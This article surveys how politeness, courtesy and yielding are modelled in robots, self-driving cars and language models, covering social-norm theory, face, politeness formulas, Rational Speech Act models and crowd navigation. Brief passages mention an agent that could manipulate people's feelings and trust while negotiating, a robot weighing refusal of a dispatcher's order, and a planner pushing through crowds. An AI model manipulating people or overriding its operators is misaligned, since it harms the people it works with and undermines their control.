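# Politeness, courtesy and yielding as social norms in robots and other autonomous agents

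## What are social norms, courtesy and politeness, and why model them in machines?

Politeness, courtesy and yielding are ways people show consideration for others through what they say and how they move. Informal rules govern them in most shared spaces. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how such rules carry over to machines, first to desktop computers and later to robots, self-driving cars and software built on language models. The machines discussed here are agents in the sense used in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), meaning that they act, observe the effect, and use it to adjust what they do next.

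When a delivery robot and a person with a pushchair reach a doorway at the same time and only one can fit through, the robot's software has to decide who goes first. If the robot has a voice, it also has to decide what to say, and people will react differently to "Move, please" and "After you". If a dispatcher worried about the delivery time then orders the robot to push through, it must obey, refuse or propose something else. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, described a similar case in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), in which a delivery robot needs a lift that a person also wants to use. The roboticist AJung Moon was working on that case by determining the norms of a particular group and programming the robot to match them.

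### What makes a rule a social norm

If people in a building let pushchairs through first, whether this is a social norm depends on why they do it. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) defines a social norm in terms of two expectations and a preference. A person has an empirical expectation when she believes that enough people in the relevant group follow the rule. She has a normative expectation when she believes that enough of them think people ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. The rule is a social norm if people prefer to follow it on condition that they hold both expectations. How many people are enough varies from person to person, and a norm can survive some violations.

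Under this definition, a norm can exist even if nobody likes it. When private opinion conflicts with normative expectation, Bicchieri predicts that people will follow the expectation, which matches what social psychologists have observed. A group can therefore maintain a norm that most of its members privately dislike, because each mistakes the others' compliance for approval. A robot designer who surveys residents about their personal preferences could miss the rule they enforce.

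The conditional preference separates norms from several things that look like them. *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of Bicchieri's *Norms in the Wild* (2016), gives the standard contrast of umbrella use. People put up an umbrella in the rain whatever their neighbours do, so umbrella use is a custom, a habit that many people happen to share.

A convention needs only the empirical expectation that others will follow it. Drivers who expect everyone else to keep right have enough reason to do the same. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, and the change went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to drive on the left when they expected others to drive on the right. Norms are harder to maintain because following one usually means giving up something one would rather have.

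Laws differ from social norms in that the state sets them out explicitly, with stated penalties, while people enforce social norms informally, through praise, gossip or ridicule. Moral norms, as Bicchieri uses the term, bind people whatever others do. For example, the fact that nobody else pays is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but the fact that others kill prisoners doesn't excuse killing one.

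Personal preferences can also produce considerate behaviour. Someone may wave the pushchair through out of kindness, and would do so even in a town where nobody else did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contrasts a stable disposition like this with a conditional one, such as a willingness to keep the shared bathroom clean if I believe my roommates do.

The bathroom example also illustrates Bicchieri's account of how a norm changes incentives. Without a norm, each of two roommates does best by leaving the cleaning to the other, second best if both clean, third best if neither does, and worst by cleaning alone. In this prisoner's dilemma, each is better off not cleaning whatever the other does, so neither cleans. Once a norm of cleaning exists and the roommates have the right expectations, shirking while the other cleans drops to third place because it brings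 disapproval, and cleaning together becomes the best outcome for both. The new game has two stable outcomes, one where both clean and one where neither does, so a norm can collapse when people stop expecting one another to follow it.

A robot with a fixed instruction to stop for people at doors has, in these terms, something closer to a custom than a norm. It will still stop in a loading bay where everyone expects machines to keep moving. To follow a norm in Bicchieri's sense, it would need an internal record of what the people around it do and approve of, and it would have to change its behaviour when that record changed.

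### Politeness, courtesy, yielding and face

Yielding means letting another person go first when paths or claims conflict. Courtesy means going to some trouble to spare someone else inconvenience. Politeness means choosing words or actions to protect another person's "face", or public self-image.

Politeness, courtesy and yielding often occur together, but they don't have to. A robot that stops for any obstacle its sensors detect yields to a pushchair just as it would to a bin, without any courtesy. A robot that takes a longer route to keep a doorway clear is courteous without yielding to anyone. A robot carrying blood to an operating theatre is polite if it apologises, explains the hurry and asks to go ahead, but the person is the one who yields.

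The idea of face comes from sociology. Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, observed that in any encounter people act out a "line", a pattern of words and gestures that expresses how they see the situation and themselves. Face is the positive social value a person claims through the line others think he is taking. Others can withdraw it if he fails to live up to it. People are under pressure to protect their own face and everyone else's, and much of the agreement in ordinary talk is lip service meant to protect face. Goffman called the study of face-saving a study of "the traffic rules of social interaction". It explains how people cross one another's paths, but not where they are going or why. He added, citing a cynical British civil servant, that people take more care over the feelings of the powerful.

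The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided face into positive face, the wish to be approved of, and negative face, the wish to be left free to act. Any utterance or action that goes against either wish is a face-threatening act. A request to step aside threatens the negative face of the person with the pushchair because it pressures her to do something. "You are blocking the door" adds a criticism, so it also threatens her positive face. Speakers can also damage their own face, as when they apologise. Refusing the dispatcher's order threatens the dispatcher's positive face, which is one reason why the wording of a refusal matters. Brown and Levinson held that both kinds of face exist in every culture and offered a formula for how much softening an act needs, but other scholars dispute how well the theory applies across cultures.

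Some computing researchers doubt that face is the right concept to use. *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (Bar-Or, Regev and colleagues, 2022) argues that the concept may be too strong for dealings with a computer, that it varies between cultures, and that the strategies built on it rely on speech, although machines also act. The paper prefers the linguist Robin Lakoff's simpler rules: do not impose, give options, be friendly. The objection about speech is weaker when a robot meets someone in a doorway. Driving at a woman's pushchair restricts her freedom of action at least as much as telling her to move, so a robot can threaten negative face without speaking.

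### Utility functions, rewards and value alignment

Engineers often specify what a robot should do with mathematical functions rather than in the language of social norms. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent tries to maximize that number. A reward function does the same at each step, and a cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed.

The usual setting for a reward function is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (where the robot and the pushchair are), a set of actions (wait, advance, speak), and a probability for each next state that depends only on the present state and the action taken. The reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is R(*s*, *a*). The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of

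R(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γR(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²R(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

This example uses invented figures for the doorway and ignores γ. The robot loses one point for every second it is delayed. Waiting for the pushchair would delay it by five seconds, while going first would make the person wait eight. If the reward function contains only the robot's own delay, the robot always goes first, because it then loses no points. If the designer also subtracts *w* points for each second the person waits, the robot loses 8*w* points by going first and 5 by waiting. It therefore yields whenever *w*, the weight that represents courtesy in this model, is greater than 0.625.

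The same figures are evidence against Malle's hope that a robot free of selfishness could pursue its goals and follow social norms in complete harmony. A delivery robot with a schedule can face the same conflict between its task and a norm as a person in a hurry, even if it isn't selfish.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is one way to find the right value of *w* without writing the reward function by hand. The designer records how people behave, assumes they are pursuing some reward, and has a program search for a reward function that would make their behaviour a good choice. If porters who are running late still hold back for pushchairs, the inferred reward function will give a stranger's waiting time a good deal of weight.

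Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which makes it difficult to infer the right one. A recording of a porter holding back doesn't show whether he does so out of kindness or because colleagues would disapprove, but the two motives would lead to different behaviour on a night shift with nobody about. Whether norms or utility functions make the better target for alignment depends partly on cases like this one.

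Value alignment is the wider project of making a machine's behaviour accord with human values and expectations. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) distinguishes values from norms as social scientists do. Values are broad priorities that hold across situations, such as equality, while norms are expectations about proper conduct in a particular role or setting. The paper reviews 281 papers on the social side of alignment, all from research on language processing between 2022 and 2025. In 75 of them, alignment meant optimising a system against objectives such as helpfulness, typically with people's preference ratings as the data. Those papers seldom model the norms behind the ratings directly. The review does not cover robotics, so it offers little evidence about how robots should yield at doorways, but it suggests that norms enter language models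 mostly through raters' preferences.

### Why people expect manners from machines

People behave as if machines had feelings that could be hurt. Clifford Nass and colleagues based a research programme on this, under the slogan "computers are social actors". In a 1999 experiment, they had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked the questions than when a second computer or a paper form did.

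Bar-Or and colleagues describe Nass and Youngme Moon's explanation that people have practised social rules so thoroughly that a few cues, such as a conversation, are enough to make them follow the rules without checking whether the reasons for them still apply. Byron Reeves and Nass went further, extrapolating from the human norm of reciprocity to argue that people who are polite to machines will expect politeness in return and be disappointed without it. Bar-Or and colleagues point out that the early experiments mostly concerned how people treat computers, and much less how people react to a computer's own manners.

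There is also a practical argument for modelling norms in machines, which holds even if no one mistakes a machine for a person. According to Malle, norms help people decide what to do, predict what is likely to happen, and know whose job is whose. A robot that knows a building's norms can better predict the people in it, because they mostly follow those norms. People can also plan around a robot that reliably waits at doors.

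Among the fields that have studied politeness, linguistics came first. In the 1960s and 1970s the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity with its own rules, such as saying as much as is needed and no more. The politeness theories of Lakoff and of Brown and Levinson grew out of that work. Software designers began writing about "etiquette" and "polite computing" in the 2000s, in reaction to programs that changed a user's home page or installed extras without asking. One of them, Christopher Miller, proposed a test that still works for robots, which is to ask how an ideal human assistant would behave in the system's place.

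Research on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs or robots share an environment, produced ways to represent norms so that machines can reason with them. Ribino and Lodato, at the Italian research institute ICAR-CNR, use a design in which a robot keeps explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They add norms as statements of what is desirable and treat other people's expectations as the motive for complying, so the robot may drop a norm when nobody expects it to comply. This implements Bicchieri's condition, although they illustrate it with a scenario and report no trial with the public. In the scenario, a robot on its way to fetch a packet from the post office bumps into someone, and a norm about apologising adds an apology to its plan. At the post office it sits on a free chair and gets up when an elderly person comes in.

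## How can a machine work out how politely to speak?

People adjust how politely they speak to suit the listener and the request. They might ask a brother to "shift up" but use more words with a judge, and an elaborate apology before a trivial request can sound sarcastic. A machine therefore needs some way to judge how much to soften each request, rather than storing one polite sentence for each job and using it on everyone. Many attempts to do this start from Brown and Levinson's theory, which appeared in 1978 and came out as a book in 1987.

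### Brown and Levinson's formula

Lumer and Buschmeier (2022), in *Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations*, write the formula as

W*ₓ* = D(*S*, *H*) + P(*H*, *S*) + R*ₓ*

Here *x* is a face-threatening act, such as a request, that speaker *S* is about to direct at hearer *H*. D is the social distance between the two, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition, which depends on situation and culture. Their sum, W, is the weight of the threat. The greater W is, the more careful the strategy the speaker should choose.

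Brown and Levinson ranked the strategies from bluntest to most careful. Suppose a hospital robot finds a visitor's bag lying across the corridor:

- A bald statement makes no attempt to protect face: "Move your bag." People speak like this to close friends, in emergencies, or when the hearer benefits ("Your headlights are on!").
- Positive politeness attends to the visitor's wish to be approved of: "You've been very patient today. Shall we move that bag so we can both get by?"
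- Negative politeness attends to her wish to be left free to act: "Sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly move your bag a little?"
- An off-record hint leaves the request unspoken: "It's a tight squeeze along here." The visitor can ignore it without having refused anything.
- With silence, the robot makes no request at all. It waits, or finds another way round.

To use the formula, a programmer must assign numbers to D, P and R and choose the totals at which the machine switches from one strategy to the next. In the following example, all the scores are invented, and each factor runs from 0 to 5. The machine makes a bald statement if the total is 4 or less, uses positive politeness from 5 to 7, uses negative politeness from 8 to 10, hints from 11 to 13, and stays silent above that.

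| The robot's request | D | P | R | W | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaner it works with daily: move a bucket | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Bald statement |
| The same cleaner: give up the lift | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | Positive politeness |
| A visiting surgeon: move a bag | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | Negative politeness |
| The same surgeon: give up the lift | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | Off-record hint |

The hint in the last row is the wrong choice if the robot needs the lift because it is carrying blood for an operation. Brown and Levinson treated urgency as a reason to speak baldly, but urgency isn't one of the three terms, so the programmer has to add a rule for it. The sum also doesn't show how much each term contributed. A total of 6 could mean a large favour asked of a workmate or a small one asked of a stranger, and the cheerful familiarity that suits the workmate may annoy the stranger.

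It also isn't obvious how much power a person has over a robot. Lumer and Buschmeier, linguists at Bielefeld University, asked 88 German speakers about this in an online questionnaire. Half rated relationships between two people, such as new or long-standing colleagues, for closeness and for the authority one had over the other. The other half did the same for relationships between a person and a robot. Respondents thought people had more authority over a robot colleague than over a human one, and they saw long-standing robot colleagues and assistants as more distant than humans in the same jobs. But they thought people had little power over a parking inspector or a restaurant admission controller, whether human or robot.

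If a programmer put these ratings into the formula, a long-standing robot colleague would get higher values of D and P than a human one, so it would have to speak more carefully. A robot parking inspector could talk much as human inspectors do. But the respondents were judging fictional relationships from the outside, and might have answered differently about a robot that had just asked them for something.

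Two other theories don't use a sum. One is Lakoff's set of three rules. The other is a set of six maxims that the linguist Geoffrey Leech proposed in 1983: tact, generosity, approbation, modesty, agreement and sympathy. Under the tact maxim, speakers play down whatever implies a burden on the other person and play up whatever implies a benefit. "Could I interrupt you for a second?" follows this maxim by making the interruption sound short.

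A designer can easily turn such rules into a checklist, but the checklist won't settle what to do when two rules conflict. When someone says "I'm so stupid", agreeing satisfies the agreement maxim but breaks the approbation maxim, which is to praise others or at least avoid criticizing them. A numerical model gives an answer in such cases, though the quality of the answer depends on the numbers used.

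### From the formula to software

Christopher Miller, who proposed the test of the ideal human assistant, also helped turn Brown and Levinson's formula into a program. *A Computational Approach to Etiquette* (Miller, Wu and Funk, 2008) describes software that works out how much politeness people expect in a situation, scores what someone says or does against that expectation, and recommends polite or impolite behaviour.

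The approach treats politeness as a balance between the face threat of an act and the value of the "redressive actions", which are the apologies, hedges, titles and gestures a speaker uses to soften it. The program calculates the face threat from power, familiarity, imposition and similar factors. People find an utterance rude when the redress falls well short of the threat.

Asking the surgeon to move a bag carried a threat of 9 in the invented scores above. If "excuse me" is worth 2 points of redress, "sorry to trouble you" 3 and "could you possibly" 4, a sentence with all three has 9 points, which matches the threat. "Could you possibly move your bag?" is 5 points short, and the surgeon may find it curt. The program recommends a sentence whose redress is close to the threat.

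The calculation also works in reverse. If the surgeon says "Shift that trolley" with no redress, a program that already rates the request as small can infer that she considers herself senior to the robot or on familiar terms with it, and can adjust its values of P and D. The team used this to let characters in simulated games interpret a human player's manners and respond in kind.

The calculation is the same for every culture, but each culture has its own library of values that sets how much weight to give rank, familiarity and particular gestures. Miller and colleagues concluded from their tests that reusing these libraries could save developers money and would give an agent a wider range of behaviour. In *Politeness and Etiquette Modeling* (2011), Miller, Ott and colleagues treat politeness as central to any practical model of a culture because it helps govern how people behave.

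A robot can also threaten face through what it does. If a person puts an item at the top of a shared list and the robot immediately removes it, saying "please" won't help much. In *Face-work for Human-Agent Joint Decision-Making*, Jeong and Hoffman (2020) therefore include face in the rule a robot uses to choose its next move. "Face-work" is Goffman's term for the things people do to protect their own and each other's face.

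Their setting is a version of a well-known team exercise about surviving in a desert. A person and an animated robot arm have to agree on the five most useful of eight items and rank them. They take turns moving items up and down the list, and either can undo what the other has done. For each possible move, the robot looks at the ranking that would result and calculates

(C − D) × F

C counts the pairs of items that the resulting ranking puts in the same order as the robot's own preferred ranking. D measures how far apart those two rankings are, and does not stand for social distance here. C − D is therefore the move's value for the task as the robot sees it. F, the face factor, is 2 if the move puts an item where the robot and the person had both wanted it from the start. It is 0 if the move reverses something the person did in the last turn or repeats one of the robot's own earlier moves,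 since repeating a move that the person has undone looks insistent and dismissive. For all other moves, F is 1. The robot makes the move with the highest score.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the best move for the task has a value of 12 but reverses the person's last choice, a neutral move has a value of 8, and a move that both sides wanted has a value of 5. Their scores are 0, 8 and 10, so the robot makes the third move, which does least for its own ranking. The rule can also produce what looks like a compromise. If the robot puts the knife first and the person moves it to third, the robot can neither repeat its own move nor reverse the person's, so it tries second place. The robot phrases its proposals as questions, such as "Could we make the knife more important?"

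Multiplying by F works as intended only while C − D is positive. When the shared ranking is still far from the robot's own, C − D can be negative, and F then has the opposite effect. Doubling −4 gives −8, which makes the agreeable move less attractive, while multiplying by 0 ranks the contradictory move above every move with a negative score. Adding a constant to C − D would fix this. A factor of 0 also prevents the robot from reversing the person's last move, however bad that move was.

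Jeong and Hoffman acknowledge that the factor is crude. It ignores degrees of threat and leaves out power and social distance, two of the three terms in Brown and Levinson's formula. They also warn that an agent that learns to negotiate this way could manipulate people's feelings and trust. They planned to compare the robot with one that ignores face, but the paper reports no results.

### Politeness as a trade-off between goals

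All of these designs start with a threat and then soften it. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) instead start with what the speaker wants and derive polite speech as the best way of getting it. They use a Rational Speech Act model, in which speakers choose words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and listeners interpret words by considering why a speaker would have chosen them.

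Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain the idea with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has to pick out one of them with a single word. The model begins with a literal listener, who goes only by what words mean. If this listener hears "blue", he gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 50% each. A speaker who wants the blue circle can predict that "blue" will succeed half the time and "circle" every time, so in the simplest version she is twice as likely to say "circle".

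A pragmatic listener reasons about that speaker. When he hears "blue", he infers that someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", so he raises the probability of the blue square to 60%, which the dictionary meaning of "blue" alone wouldn't justify.

The same reasoning applies to politeness, with opinions in place of shapes. Suppose a colleague asks how his talk went, and it was bad. The speaker can say that it was "bad", "not bad" or "good". Hearing these answers would leave a literal listener 90%, 40% and 10% sure, respectively, that the talk was bad. These figures and the weights below are invented.

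The informational utility of a remark is the natural logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the truth. It is zero when he is certain of the truth and falls steeply as he is misled. The social utility measures how good the remark makes him feel, represented here by the remaining probability that the talk was good. If *w* is the weight on information, the speaker's total is

*w* × ln(probability of "bad") + (1 − *w*) × (probability of "good")

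| | "Bad" | "Not bad" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener's probability that the talk was bad | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Informational utility | −0.11 | −0.92 | −2.30 |
| Social utility | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Total if *w* = 0.5 | **0.00** | −0.16 | −0.70 |
| Total if *w* = 0.2 | 0.06 | **0.30** | 0.26 |
| Total if *w* = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.45 | **0.58** |

With a weight of 0.5 on information, the speaker tells the blunt truth. At 0.2 she says "not bad", and at 0.1 she tells a white lie. "Not bad" is the best choice for any weight between about 0.18 and 0.38. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (2025) describes the same two-part sum and explains why the vague phrase can be the best choice. "Not bad" fits a wide range of opinions, so it informs the listener less than "bad" does, but it suits a speaker who wants both to convey the truth and to spare his feelings.

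The full model adds the speaker's wish to appear both kind and honest. For this it needs a pragmatic listener who jointly infers from a remark how good the performance was and how much the speaker values honesty relative to kindness. A listener who hears "terrible" can be fairly sure that the performance was terrible and that the speaker wasn't trying to be nice. "Amazing" is harder to interpret, because the performance may deserve it or the speaker may just be kind.

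A more sophisticated speaker anticipates these inferences. She gets presentational utility from a remark to the extent that it leads the listener to the picture of her that she wants him to have. Her total utility is

*ω*₁ × informational utility + *ω*₂ × social utility + *ω*₃ × presentational utility − cost

where each *ω* is a weight and the cost is higher for longer sentences. She doesn't always pick the remark with the highest total, but the higher a remark's total, the more likely she is to choose it.

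The speaker's choice of words depends on how she wants to appear. She gushes if she wants to look kind, and criticises directly if she wants to look honest, because kindness could never explain a remark like "it was terrible". She prefers indirect remarks such as "it wasn't terrible" only if she wants to look both kind and honest.

Yoon and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, then tested the model with 202 people in the United States. Each participant read twelve short scenarios, such as one in which Bob asks Ann about his poem. They saw Ann's true opinion, shown as zero to three hearts, and her goal, which was to give accurate feedback, to make Bob feel good, or to do both. They were told nothing about how Ann might want to come across. They then built her answer from two menus, one offering "It was" or "It wasn't" and the other "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

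When the work was poor, people chose "wasn't" more often if Ann had both goals than if she had only one. The full model accounted for 97% of the variance in their choices, compared with 96% for a version without the social term and 92% for one without the presentational term. Because these percentages are so close, the researchers compared the versions using Bayes factors, which measure how well each model predicts the data and penalise it for flexibility. The data were at least 50,000 times more likely under the full model than under the runner-up. The full model was also the only version to reproduce people's strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when the work deserved zero hearts and Ann had both goals.

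When Ann was supposed to be both kind and informative, the fitted weights were 0.36 on information, 0.11 on actually making Bob feel good, and 0.54 on how she came across. Surprisingly, the weight on how she came across was the largest under all three goals, even when her only goal was to give accurate feedback. In this experiment, tact had more to do with the impression Ann made than with Bob's feelings, which gives some support to Goffman's view that people look after their own face too.

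The researchers estimated the weights separately for each goal from participants' answers. The model therefore explains how a speaker with given weights will talk, but not how a situation sets those weights. Brown and Levinson's distance, power and imposition are obvious candidates for the factors that set them, and Lumer and Buschmeier worked on adding social influences to a Rational Speech Act model in another 2022 paper.

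In this model, politeness results from maximising utility, so a designer who wants a tactful machine can give it a utility function with the right terms. Which terms to include and where their weights should come from are still open questions. The presentational term comes closest to a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because it depends on what the speaker expects others to think of her. But it includes no belief about what people ought to say, and a speaker might care about her image even in a group with no rule about what to say.

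### How well the models fit real speech

The oldest objection to Brown and Levinson is that they took one kind of politeness to be universal. The linguist Sachiko Ide explained politeness by social norms instead. A Japanese speaker has to choose a more or less formal verb ending even for a remark about the weather, which neither asks anything of the listener nor criticises anyone. A formula based on the threat in an utterance would give the remark a score near zero and would not explain the choice of ending. A robot speaking Japanese would need a rule about relationships as well as a score for threats.

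The formula also poorly predicts when English speakers say "please". Chalfoun, Rossi and Stivers (2025), in *The Magic Word?*, searched about 17 hours of video of everyday American and British conversation and found 1,060 requests, of which 69 (7%) contained the word. According to the formula, people should say it more often to strangers, to those with more power and when asking for more. But children said "please" to adults in 10% of requests and adults said it to children in 8%, and neither rate differed significantly from the 6% among adults. The size of the request didn't explain the use of "please" either.

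People mostly said "please" when the other person had already shown reluctance or was busy with something the request would interrupt. Chalfoun and colleagues conclude that politeness depends on what is happening at that moment, which a theory of fixed relationships leaves out. Their collection has only 15 requests involving strangers, however, and "please" is only one way to soften a request. A defender of the formula could also count an interruption as a larger imposition and so raise R. Even then, the robot in the corridor would need to observe whether the visitor is on the phone, because a table of ranks and relationships doesn't contain that information.

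Miller's software uses different values for each culture. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) examines which values differ between British and American English. In the first of three experiments, 49 people read remarks such as "You've been very helpful" and rated how helpful the speaker had found the other person. British readers took "quite" as weaker than Americans did, and "very" as stronger.

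One explanation is that the British expect more politeness and so discount what they hear. To test this, the researchers gave new participants the same descriptions from a narrator, who had no listener to be polite to. The difference over "very" disappeared, but the difference over "quite" remained, which suggests that "quite" means something else in Britain. A third group rated how polite each remark was.

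The researchers then fitted a model based on Yoon's to the interpretations from the first experiment, letting different parts of it vary between the two countries. Varying only the meaning of "quite" gave most of the improvement in fit. The penalty for adding a word and the weight on being informative also mattered, especially in combination. Varying the weight on kindness made no difference, and removing the kindness term barely worsened the fit. A designer adapting an American robot for Britain would therefore do more good by teaching it what "quite" means there than by increasing the weight it puts on kindness.

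This doesn't show that kindness is irrelevant. Machino and colleagues measured social utility with the politeness ratings, which they suggest may have reflected other things, such as sarcasm or exaggeration. They also gave each country a single set of values, which would hide differences between regions and classes. Comparing Britain and the United States is also a weak test of a theory meant to cover every culture.

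Yoon's participants chose from eight sentences, but language models can also be tested on what they write freely. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) first gave the original menus to a range of models from 2024, since replaced by newer ones. The larger models came fairly close to people. The rank correlation with human choices was 0.75 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, though only 0.41 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and close to zero for the smallest models. Like people, the best-fitting open model preferred "wasn't terrible" when the work was poor and the speaker wanted to be both kind and informative. Models sometimes softened their verdicts even when the goal was only to inform. They also tended to settle on a single answer where people's answers varied.

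Zhao and Hawkins then removed the menus and collected free answers from 156 people and three of the stronger models. Only 35 of the 1,248 answers softened a judgement with a negated adjective, the device at the centre of Yoon's experiment. For poor work, the models often combined a compliment with a suggestion, which the eight sentences on the menus don't allow.

A separate group of 156 people compared the answers and preferred the model's to the human's in 66% of trials. An analysis based on Brown and Levinson's categories found that as the work got better, people stopped hedging and simply praised it. The models also praised more, but kept using negative politeness, such as hedging and indirect phrasing, even when there was little to soften. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that this comes from training that puts avoiding harm ahead of warmth, and that listeners may take hedged praise as fainter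 than intended. They didn't test either idea, and the mix of strategies did not explain which answers people preferred.

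## How can a robot or car work out when to give way?

Many encounters in corridors and on roads happen without speech, and people judge a machine there by how it moves. To give way at the right moment, a robot or car has to predict where people are going and how its own movement will affect them.

The first robots to guide visitors round museums were RHINO, in Bonn in 1997, and MINERVA, in Washington in 1998. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) explains that both treated visitors as obstacles that don't react. They handled thousands of requests for tours, but robots of this type tend to block people's paths. They can also fall into a "reciprocal dance", in which the robot's move surprises a person, the person reacts in a way the robot hasn't planned for, and the two hesitate in front of each other.

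### Personal space and social forces

One remedy was to charge the robot for coming too close. Proxemics, which the anthropologist Edward Hall developed in the 1960s, is the study of the distances people keep from one another. Engineers turned those distances into costs, and the robot looked for the path with the lowest total. Mavrogiannis and colleagues give the general form as

cost of own path + *λ* × social cost

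The first part covers things like travel time. The social cost depends on the robot's path and on where it predicts people will be. The weight *λ* (lambda) works like *w* in the doorway example, so the higher it is, the further the robot will detour to keep its distance from them.

Penalising a robot for being close to people prevents some rude behaviour, but does little to keep it out of their way. A robot can stay two metres from a woman with a pushchair and still occupy the doorway she was heading for.

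Physicists approached the same problem by modelling the pedestrians. In the mid-1990s Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, described walkers as if forces were pushing and pulling them. The forces aren't physical. They stand for a person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. Leaving out attractions such as shop windows and friends, a walker's acceleration is

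(desired velocity − actual velocity) / *τ* + repulsion from people and walls

where *τ* (tau) is the time a walker takes to get back to the desired pace. Helbing and Molnár set it at half a second and noted that smaller values make the walkers more aggressive. Their average walker wants to move at 1.34 metres per second, so after a complete stop the first term pulls her forward at 2.68 m/s². Repulsion falls off exponentially with distance. With their figures, someone standing half a metre ahead pushes her back at about 1.3 m/s², but at one metre the push is only about 0.25 m/s². People outside her field of view count for half as much.

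When Helbing and Molnár simulated two groups trying to pass through a narrow door in opposite directions, the groups took turns. Once one person had got through, others going the same way could follow easily. The pressure of the group on the other side then built up until it stopped the flow and that group started going through instead. The direction could change several times, a pattern well known to observers of real crowds.

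The simulated walkers don't use a strategy or keep track of whose turn it is, so they aren't following a social norm of turn-taking in Bicchieri's sense. Steering a robot by the same repulsions also wouldn't make it considerate, because the repulsions add up and the robot would give way more readily to a jostling crowd than to one person waiting patiently with a pushchair.

### The freezing robot problem

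Robots that take great care to avoid people may stop moving altogether. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. When a scene is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes pointless evasive manoeuvres, even though a person could walk through.

Growing uncertainty is part of the cause. A simple planner predicts each person's path separately, and its error grows the further ahead it predicts. Suppose two people are walking side by side down a corridor four metres wide. Each is half a metre across, and the robot's uncertainty about their position grows by 30 centimetres on either side every second. One second ahead, the two zones the robot must avoid take up 2.2 metres, which leaves room to pass. Three seconds ahead, they take up 4.6 metres, so the corridor appears blocked.

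Several research groups therefore tried to improve the predictions or cap the uncertainty. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that this isn't enough. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would walk, it would find no gap between people walking shoulder to shoulder. It would have to go around them, although they would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot making way for people this way hit the wall.

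People get through crowds because everyone adjusts a little to make room for everyone else. Trautman's planner therefore predicts all the paths together, including the robot's own. It starts from the paths each person might take to a likely destination, such as a pizza bar or drinks machine, and favours combinations in which the people and the robot make room for one another. The robot then follows the path predicted for it.

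*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) describes 488 robot runs through a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology at lunchtime. At densities of nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human operator with a remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner, which used a method common in museum-guide robots, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

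Other engineers have reduced freezing without a full model of cooperation. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will leave the robot stuck or in the way, and steers the robot round that zone early. In challenging scenes, this method cut the rate of freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods.

A robot that relies on cooperation leaves some of the yielding to people. The cafeteria comparisons measured safety and efficiency, but not how much the diners minded giving way. A less restrained planner with the same model of how people react could push through a crowd simply because it predicts that everyone will get out of the way.

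### The courtesy term

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) observe in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that selfish cost functions, which cover only the car's own safety, speed and comfort, did little harm when self-driving cars only predicted what people would do and kept clear. Newer planners also predict how people will respond to the car. If such a planner predicts that a driver will brake when the car cuts in, a selfish cost function favours cutting in.

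Their solution is to add the inconvenience to the other driver to the car's costs:

total cost = own cost + *λ* × courtesy term

courtesy term = max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in a reference case)

The courtesy term measures how much worse off the other driver is than in a reference case where the car causes her no avoidable trouble. Having to brake, slow down or come too close to another car makes her worse off. The term can't fall below zero, so the car gets no credit for making her better off than in the reference case. Sun and colleagues justify this with a finding from psychology that people feel losses more keenly than gains.

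The car computes the driver's best response to each candidate plan, adds up each plan's costs, and picks the plan with the lowest total. It carries out the first step and then plans again. This method needs the driver's cost function and assumes that the driver only reacts to the car and never tries to influence it.

The next table uses invented penalty scores for a car moving into a human driver's lane. The car can cut in sharply in front of her, merge in front of her with a wide gap, or wait and merge behind her.

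| Plan | Cost to the robot car | Extra cost to the human | Total if *λ* = 0.2 | Total if *λ* = 1 | Total if *λ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 1 | 5 | **2.0** | 6 | 21 |
| Leave a wide gap | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | **4** | 7 |
| Merge behind | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 6 | **6** |

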